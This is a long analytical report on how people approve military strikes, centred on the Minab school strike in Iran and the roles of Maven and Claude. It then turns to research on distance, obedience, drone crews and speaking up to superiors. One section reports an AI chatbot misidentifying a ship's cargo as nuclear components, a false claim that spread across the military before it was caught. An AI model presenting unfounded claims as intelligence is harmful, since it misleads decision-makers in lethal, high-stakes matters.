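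Algorithms usually put a moving truck on the screen. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are more than two years old, and the software has probably improved. Judging by these figures, a person has a fair chance of correcting a wrong label if they can see the picture, but almost none if they see only the label.

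Software may correctly recognise an object without showing the approver what they most need to know. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, Shabibi reports. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that didn't show who was inside, which determined whether it was a legitimate target.

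Fixed military sites usually go through a different process. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the Minab compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. US Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

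Maven can then suggest targets from the data it holds, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise the relevant documents. The summaries save a lot of reading, but if the documents don't mention a school, the summaries won't either. An approver may also be less likely to open the originals once they have a readable summary.

### The school and the naval base

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the rest of the base, and a separate entrance. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports these details from a CNN investigation published in July 2026.

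In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the observation never reached commanders. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. If each review started from the entry that listed the building as a naval facility, the reviews added little independent evidence.

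The problem extended beyond one building. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not directly address them and instead described its analysts' work as thorough.

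Old photographs are only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But the fence and the separate entrance were visible by 2016, so a photograph from 2019 should have shown them. Reviewers may have seen them and not realised what they meant, or the label may have come from older material and nobody revisited it when the newer image arrived. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, noted in response to CNN's report that the intelligence on many targets was more than a decade old, which fits the second explanation.

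Albergotti argues that the last reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current images with older ones. A wall inside a naval base looks ordinary to a viewer who doesn't know it is new. An internet search would have revealed more than another look at the photograph, since, according to Reuters, even Iranian business listings included the school.

### The warnings before the strike

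Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war.

A warning that the whole list was out of date was enough reason for these commanders to hold back targets until someone had checked them, whether or not they knew about the school. It is not publicly known whether the warnings reached the person who approved this strike. If they did not, officers had to approve targets without knowing that the data were stale, even though other officers knew.

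American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Commanders still have a legal duty to verify targets, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began vetting them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

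A basic check of the list would have been laborious but feasible. In a single day, 21 analysts on duty around the clock could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, enough to search the internet and compare two satellite images. Doubtful cases would have taken longer, and some would have needed new images or an Arabic or Persian speaker. But staff had compiled much of the list long before the war, so they could have done much of the checking before the day of the strikes.

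Commanders could have attacked Iran's leaders on the first day and postponed strikes on fixed sites whose files were old. The best argument for haste is surprise. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a delay might have let him and other leaders escape. A naval building could not be moved, although people might have used a delay to take weapons out of it.

The later course of the war also weakens the case for haste. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month. That is about 430 a day, less than half the pace of the first 24 hours and about the same as Israel's in the first 35 days of the Gaza war. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. More checking at the start would therefore have delayed many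 sound strikes without preventing them.

### What investigators have established

The death tolls differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, mostly children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster puts the total at 168 in PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Common Dreams reports that more than 150 schoolchildren and over a dozen teachers died, which roughly fits the Iranian total but not O'Connor's count of 120 children. Frankel (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war in the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

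By 26 November the Pentagon had still released no findings from its independent investigation of the strike, O'Connor reports. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same article relays CNN's report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

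The UN mission published its conclusions first, on 17 September. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission also concluded that the missile, a Tomahawk, was aimed at the school. If so, neither faulty guidance nor a near miss on the base explains the deaths, and anyone who checked only that the missile's coordinates matched the file would have found nothing wrong.

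Two days later, the Iranian state outlet PressTV reported on the American inquiry in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). The article cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the United States knew within hours that its forces were responsible. PressTV belongs to a government at war with the United States, but the claim is consistent with the account of one of CNN's sources, who said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

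Most of what the public knows about the file, the warnings and the vetting therefore comes from unnamed officials, through newspapers and CNN. Some of these officials may have wanted to shift blame to another office. Still, the accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date, and outsiders can check the fence and the business listings.

### Whether AI was at fault

Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, reported on 18 March that the strike resulted from human error and not from AI, which many people had blamed in the first days. In his account, people compiled the list, missed the changes in the satellite images, and either overlooked the public information or failed to add it to the database. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintained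 the list.

O'Connor summarises later reporting differently, writing that media reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. He doesn't explain who relied on which program, or for what. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

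Accounts of what the software did that day also conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes language models as tools for summarising documents and says they are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Part of the conflict may be over the word "suggest". A program that moves a building from an old list to the top of today's has suggested a target, even though a person supplied the label.

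There is no public evidence that Maven misidentified an image of the school as a naval base. The stronger case against the software is that it helped staff work through an outdated list faster than anyone could check it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI "can speed up that type of error" if it only copies existing tasks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. An outdated database, for example, can introduce errors into hundreds of entries at once.

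Albergotti's argument that AI would have caught the mistake shows that the military could have built a useful check, but Maven could still have made the problem worse by increasing the pace. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing entries with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Wall Street Journal had warned that the military underfunded human review of lethal decisions.

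The strike might have happened without Maven, because the wrong label was already in the database and staffs working more slowly have bombed the wrong buildings before. The Pentagon has not released the system's logs, which investigators would need to judge how much the software contributed. The logs should record when staff last opened the entry, what the approver could see and how long the approval took.

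### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, first reported the incident. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says they called off the operation after officials determined that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

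Officials caught the chatbot's false claim in time but missed the false label that people had supplied at Minab. This was probably in part because the ship was a single case with enormous stakes, the report alarmed people as soon as it arrived, and forces needed time to prepare, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 entries on a list of Iranian military targets, where a naval facility would not have seemed surprising.

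Someone also traced the claim about the ship back to the chatbot. This was difficult because a person had written the analysis, as Walker (2026) points out in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*. A commander reading a report under an analyst's name has no reason to suspect that its main claim came from a chatbot. Dwoskin reported the same problem among senior Israeli commanders.

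The incident is only mildly reassuring. It shows that people can stop an operation based on a machine's mistake, but by then the report had spread across the military and forces had begun to move. Nobody outside the military can count the false reports that officials didn't catch.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One case cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less likely. Shabibi looked for a pattern in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced harm. The table uses the Airwars counts for the two years on either side of that date, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

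| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the later period would have had about 60 deaths. So 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a rise of this size could easily be due to chance.

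The larger problem is that the rules for strikes loosened shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. That change alone could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths from each. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders can't compare those that did with those that didn't, and Airwars' partner The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The figures are evidence against any claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian deaths in Somalia, but they don't show that Maven caused any of those deaths.

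### The most an attentive approver can catch

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To do so they need some sign that a recommendation is wrong, and a simple limit shows how much depends on this. Let q be the share of wrong nominations for which the approver can see such a sign. Assume that the remaining wrong nominations look exactly like sound ones. The approver must then refuse them at the same rate as sound ones, which is the false refusal rate f. Even an approver who notices every visible sign has a catch rate h of at most

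h = q + (1 − q) × f

The table gives this maximum for an approver who refuses 5% of sound nominations.

| Share of wrong nominations with a visible sign | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% |

To catch 91% of wrong nominations, and so cut wrong approvals from 10% to 1%, this approver would need to see a sign of trouble in about 91% of them. More time, better training and greater scepticism can help an approver catch more of the errors that show such a sign, but the approver can catch the rest only by using the extra time to find evidence elsewhere.

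An approver could refuse entries that lack evidence, for instance by sending back every one without a recent photograph. That would have stopped the Minab strike if the entry showed the date of its imagery, or if the approver also refused entries with no date. It would also have held up every valid target with an old file, the delay commanders were reportedly trying to avoid. An approver who lacked the authority to cause that delay, and who saw only coordinates and the words "naval facility", had no grounds for refusing the school without also refusing every real naval facility on the list.

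## Approving force from a distance

Someone who approves a strike from far away often cannot see the people it will kill. Many writers on war think this makes approval easier. If they are right, distance makes approvers less likely to catch errors and also less likely to refuse on principle, because they may feel little reluctance to kill someone they see only as an entry in a file.

Physical distance is how far the approver is from the victim. Sensory distance is how little of the victim the approver sees and hears. Causal distance is how many steps and other people's decisions come between the approval and the death. For most of the history of war, all three increased together, but with drones and target lists, one can now increase without the others.

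| Role | Physical distance | What the person sees | Steps before the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot, 1918 | About 100 yards | The enemy aircraft | Pulls the trigger |
| Bomber crew, 1940s | Up to 25,000 feet | A burning city | Releases the bombs |
| Drone crew | Thousands of miles | Close-up video, often for days | Fires the missile |
| Approver of a target list | Any | A name, score or location | Others plan, order and carry out the strike |

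### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who tested volunteers in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man an electric shock whenever the man made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of the first 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and stuttering.

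Milgram then varied the set-up. The table gives some of the results that *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked against his original data sheets.

| Set-up | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victim in another room, with no cries | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Victim in another room, with audible cries | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant held the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
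| Participant read the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two fellow participants refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Obedience fell by more than half between the version without cries and the one in which participants touched the victim. Adding the cries made almost no difference, but the victim in the quieter version still banged on the wall at 300 volts. Nobody stopped before then, and five people stopped at that point. In a pilot experiment in which the victim gave no sign, almost everyone went to 450 volts, according to Scientific American. An approver working from a list is closer to that pilot than to any version in the table.

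Causal distance also had a large effect. When someone else pressed the switch, all but three participants kept helping. Part of the increase in obedience may come from the example of a colleague who obeyed, but in another version two colleagues urged the participant to continue and only 72.5% went to the end. Most approvers likewise leave the final action to someone else. But unlike Milgram's helper, an approver can stop the process by withholding consent, and knowing that may make them feel more responsible.

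When participants chose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum, even though the victim was out of sight. Distance therefore didn't make people want to cause harm, but it seems to have made them less able to resist an order to do it. They resisted far better once the person giving the order had left the room. An approver in a headquarters is far from the victim and close to the commander, which is the opposite of the conditions that helped participants resist.

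### Doubts about Milgram

With 40 people in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points between two versions could easily be due to chance, and the drop from 62.5% to 40% is only slightly larger. To get a larger sample, Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions, with 740 participants in total. They found that closeness to the victim, a less direct role, the experimenter's absence and the refusal of peers each had a significant effect on obedience after adjusting for the others.

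Pooling results cannot fix problems with Milgram's procedure. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than the published account suggests. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, scholars who studied the archives also found that Milgram debriefed participants less fully, and distressed them more, than he had reported.

Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. It is easier to doubt the suffering of a man in another room than that of a man whose hand you are holding down, so disbelief may explain some of the extra obedience at a distance.

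Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial one that stopped at 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let out. At that point 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of the original. When participants had first watched one other person refuse, 63% were ready to continue. A single dissenter may have less influence than two, although stopping so early also left less time for the refusal to affect participants.

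Burger didn't vary the distance to the victim, but a Polish team led by Tomasz Grzyb varied the positions of the people involved. The team did this within a single experiment because Milgram had compared groups tested at different times. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that people obeyed more when the authority was close, which supports Milgram's finding about the absent experimenter.

### Killing ladybirds by video link

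Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested remote killing in 2017 without ordering anyone to continue. They showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds, which the researchers chose because people like them. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill them all. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room and saw and heard it by video, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

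Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those using video. Among those using video, it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was nearby or 2,000 miles away on the other side of the country. Rutchick told CSUN Today, his university's news service, that this surprised him (*It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance*, 2017).

The experiment avoids the problem of obedience to a pushy experimenter, but an insect is a weak stand-in for a person, and the students had no reason to think that one ladybird deserved to die more than another. The results also suggest that a video feed does not fully replace being there, since the remote students could watch the machine work and still killed more than those who were present.

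### Grossman's thesis and Marshall's numbers

Dave Grossman, a psychologist and former US Army officer, made the best-known general argument about distance in his 1995 book *On Killing*. He argues that most people intensely resist killing another person, and that this resistance weakens with distance. In his account, it is strongest for a soldier with a bayonet and almost absent in a bomber crew, who can deny to themselves that they are killing any particular person.

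Language can help with the denial. In *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British drone crews, Lee recalls that Group Captain Leonard Cheshire, describing a raid on Cologne, wrote that the morale of the German citizen was burning along with the city. The official directive of February 1942 had also named civilian morale as the main object of the bombing.

Grossman's evidence for the underlying resistance relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. Marshall wrote in 1947 that only 15 to 25% of American riflemen fired their weapons in combat during the Second World War, and said he had learned this by interviewing infantry companies soon after they fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of such statistics. An officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

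Even if Marshall's figure were right, it would not show that the riflemen who didn't fire were unwilling to kill. Some would have been pinned down or had nothing to shoot at. Marshall also thought that men who worked a machine gun as a team fired much more reliably, although they were about as close to the enemy as the riflemen. This suggests that comrades influenced firing more than distance did. Marshall's numbers therefore offer little support for Grossman's thesis, which rests more on experiments like Milgram's and on soldiers' accounts.

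### What drone crews see and feel

Drone crews challenge the idea that physical distance makes killing easy. They may sit in Nevada or Lincolnshire, but they often watch the same place for days or months. They see a person's routine and family and may then be ordered to shoot, as WRVO (2011) reported. Lee, who drew on 90 interviews with members of Britain's Reaper drone force, compares the best view from the aircraft's camera to that of a First World War pilot about 100 yards from his target. One operator told him about helping on a children's school trip and, 18 hours after getting home, watching a prisoner's beheading that he could not stop.

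Crews react to what they see. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about 74% of the American drone pilots whom Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo interviewed had an emotional reaction to their first strike, and that all of them said the job was not like a game. Previous combat experience made little difference.

Medical studies find that most crews nevertheless do not develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

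| Group | People studied | Share with PTSD | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force drone operators, 2014 | 1,084 | 4.3% | Symptoms in an anonymous survey |
| US Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed a traumatic event, 2019 | 715 | 6.15% | Symptoms in an online survey |
| US Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | 2,856 | 3.26% | Diagnoses in medical records |
| Other enlisted US soldiers, 2012–2014 | About 675,700 | 6.87% | Diagnoses in medical records |

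The 2014 figure comes from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which contrasts it with rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment. The paper also notes that medical records showed PTSD in fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators. Concealment probably explains some of the gap between the survey and the records, since pilots can lose the right to fly if they are diagnosed. But only 49% of operators answered the survey, so its figure could be too high or too low.

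The Army figures come from *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022). After adjusting for age, combat experience and other differences, the paper found that drone operators were still 34% less likely than other soldiers to be diagnosed with PTSD. Doctors had also screened them less often. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), a small Israeli study, similarly found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 drone operators were well below the level for a diagnosis.

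PTSD is a poor measure of reluctance to kill, however, because it often follows danger to oneself, and drone crews face almost none. Moral injury is more relevant. Psychologists use the term for lasting distress after someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, August 2026) presented results from about 370 people who work with drones. Moral injury was most strongly linked to events that harmed non-combatants or left the person feeling responsible. The survey in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) found a similar pattern for PTSD symptoms, which were more common among people who had more often seen the enemy kill bystanders or felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries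 or deaths.

These people still seem to feel the difference between killing a fighter and killing a bystander, and principled refusal depends on that. But their distress doesn't show that they refused. Most of Milgram's sweating, trembling volunteers went on to 450 volts, and Campo's pilots described their feelings about strikes they had carried out. The surveys also miss anyone who left because of what they had seen, a possibility Colon Rivera and colleagues raise. If the most troubled people leave, those who remain to approve and carry out strikes will be the ones who object least.

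Better data on health may come soon. Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that the American defence act for 2026 orders a study of drone crews' mental health. The study must also cover analysts who examine combat images or assess targets, and the Pentagon has a year to deliver the results, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). The topics DefenseScoop lists include burnout, moral injury and witnessing strikes remotely, but not how often anyone objected to a strike.

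### When the approver sees only a list

Someone who approves targets from a list may see nothing of the person, unlike drone crews, who are troubled by what they see. When Lavender marked someone as a suspected junior militant, the only personal detail officers had to confirm was that the target was male.

Armed forces could not easily give the people who approve target lists the view that a drone crew has. In 2014 the US Air Force kept about 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock. If each patrol had watched one target a day, covering the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken more than two weeks.

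A target list also separates the person who can veto a strike from the people who can see the target. A drone crew striking an approved target may see something troubling but assume that someone senior has already dealt with it, and the approver may assume that the crew will hold fire if anything looks wrong. With a cruise missile, no crew may be watching. The British Storm Shadow flies more than 500 kilometres to a target programmed in advance, and the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab was the same kind of weapon.

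People far down the chain can still feel guilty. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient. Renic and Schwarz recount in *Crimes of Dispassion* how the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him about people who cause harm unknowingly and indirectly, like screws in a machine. Eatherly's guilt came too late to change anything, but he knew what the bomb had done, whereas someone who approves 1,000 entries may never learn what happened to any of them.

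Physical closeness alone would not solve the problem. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. When his snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement and radio intercepts seemed to confirm it, he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos was on the same mountain as his targets but relied on what others told him. Video is not always enough either: in 2010, a drone crew misread a convoy of civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan.

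Showing approvers more of the people on a list could make them refuse more often in general, or it could help them recognize a specific strike they should refuse. A photograph of a man with his children would probably lead to more refusals whether or not he was a militant, which would raise both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. A photograph of children walking into a building labelled "naval facility" would give approvers a reason to refuse that particular strike.

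## Rank and the willingness to challenge

The first person to notice that a strike is wrong is often someone junior, such as an analyst watching the video. The approver can act on what the analyst saw only if the analyst reports it. But a difference in rank or standing, called the authority gradient, makes junior team members reluctant to tell a superior that he is making a mistake. The best evidence about this comes from aviation, because cockpit recorders preserve what crews said before a crash.

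### Two questions on the runway

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 stood at the end of a foggy runway on Tenerife while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing along it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* reproduces the cockpit transcripts. The KLM copilot pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The tower gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the copilot was still reading the route back, and this time the copilot did not object.

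As the plane gathered speed, the flight engineer heard the Pan American crew say they would report when they were clear of the runway. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked. The captain did not understand, so the engineer asked again. "Oh, yes," the captain said emphatically. Neither the flight engineer nor the first officer raised it again, and about 13 seconds later the planes collided, killing 583 people.

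Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's "great prestige" may have made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making such an error. The investigators could not ask them, because everyone aboard the KLM plane died. Radio interference also partly masked the tower's order to wait, and the captain was close to a limit on working hours that he could be prosecuted for exceeding.

The wording of the two challenges may still have mattered. The copilot stated a fact that called for an obvious next step, and the captain told him to take it. The engineer asked a question, which the captain could dismiss in two words. The engineer's own life was also at stake, so he had a much stronger reason to persist than an analyst watching drone video from another continent.

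### What accident records show

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or contributing factor. It identifies 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the accidents. First officers, who rank below the captain, made 54 of the 70 failures.

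| Type of original error | Number | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |

Captains made 49 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions. A first officer can easily mention a forgotten switch, because nobody will argue about it. Telling a captain to abandon a landing is harder, because it questions his judgement and there may be no obvious moment to do it. Approving a strike is more like deciding whether to land than remembering a switch.

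The NTSB could not tell whether the silent crew members had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing. It also studied only accidents, so its figures don't show how often a junior crew member spoke up and prevented an accident. The same limit applies to the air-defence emergencies.

Of the 15 crews for which records existed, 11 crashed on the first day the captain and first officer flew together. The study doesn't report how common new pairings were on safe flights. But if unfamiliarity makes people slower to speak up, armed forces should worry, because their analysts, drone crews and commanders may never have met.

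### Crew resource management

Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information and question each other's decisions. The American programme that the NTSB endorsed combines classroom teaching, regular simulator practice with video feedback, and reinforcement from instructors and managers on the job. Captains learn to invite doubts, and junior crew members learn to argue for what they think is right even when it causes conflict.

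Many courses teach a script for raising a concern in steps. One version is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The table applies it to the engineer's problem on Tenerife.

| Step | What the engineer could have said |
|---|---|
| Probe | Is the Pan American plane off the runway? |
| Alert | I think it is still on the runway. |
| Challenge | We should stop until the tower confirms that it has gone. |
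| Emergency | Stop now. |

The engineer probed twice and went no further. With so few seconds left, he would have had to go straight to the last step. Some airlines also let the junior pilot do more than speak up. Under their two-challenge rule, the junior pilot may take control if the captain doesn't adequately answer two challenges.

Challenging another pilot's mistakes is hard to practise in a simulator, because a good pilot may not make any. The NTSB proposed telling the flying pilot to make some on purpose, so that the other pilot always has something to catch. It accepted that this could teach bad habits but thought the benefits were greater.

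There is better evidence that CRM changes crews' behaviour than that it reduces accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, had better attitudes afterwards and often worked together better in simulators. They could not establish that it made flying safer. Research that the NTSB cites also found that the improvement in attitudes tends to disappear without regular refreshers.

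Passenger deaths on American airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but CRM was only one of many changes in those years. GAO, the congressional audit office, examined 169 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in about 15 accidents the pilots did not use CRM principles correctly. "The Problem that Never Went Away" is a subtitle in a later presentation by Sumwalt, in *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*.

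### Nurses and surgeons

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment on deference in medicine. A stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would refuse. Approvers' predictions of their own behavior are therefore weak evidence of how they will act.

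About half of the nurses said afterwards that they had noticed the excessive dose, so the experiment's result combines nurses who missed the error with nurses who noticed it and obeyed anyway. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it. Both experiments were small, but the difference suggests that people refuse more readily when they understand the danger and can talk to someone else.

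Later trials suggest that the senior person's behaviour matters a great deal. In 2014 Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. When the surgeon made a scripted mistake in a simulated operation, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. Training junior people may not work as reliably. Raemer and colleagues reported in 2016 that a workshop on speaking up made no significant difference to how 71 practising anaesthetists behaved in a simulation. The two trials don't prove that training senior people works better, because students may be easier to influence than experienced doctors. But armed forces have at least as much reason to try it.

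### Children in the convoy

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 civilians and wounding 12. A special forces captain had approved the strike because he thought the vehicles were bringing Taliban fighters to attack his men. He could not see the vehicles. A drone had followed them for three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and he relied on what its crew in Nevada reported.

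A team of screeners in Florida watched the same video. *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) describes the lead screener as a civilian contractor with no direct line to the captain. She typed messages to the drone crew, who spoke by radio to a sergeant beside the captain.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction based on the Army's investigation, describes how the drone's crew responded to the screeners' reports. When the screeners reported a child near one of the vehicles, the camera operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. When they then reported two children, the pilot passed this on as two "possible children".

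Later, without consulting the screeners, the crew told the sergeant that the children looked like early teenagers. The screeners then changed their report to a single adolescent. The sergeant replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The lead screener told investigators she had used "adolescents" for people who seemed to be between seven and 13. The dead included boys aged three and four, and nobody had told the helicopter crews about any children, according to Cockburn's *Kill Chain*.

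The screeners gave another warning, which the drone crew never passed on. When the vehicles turned away from the captain's troops, the crew suspected that they were moving round to attack from the side. The screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, then that they were too far away for such an attack.

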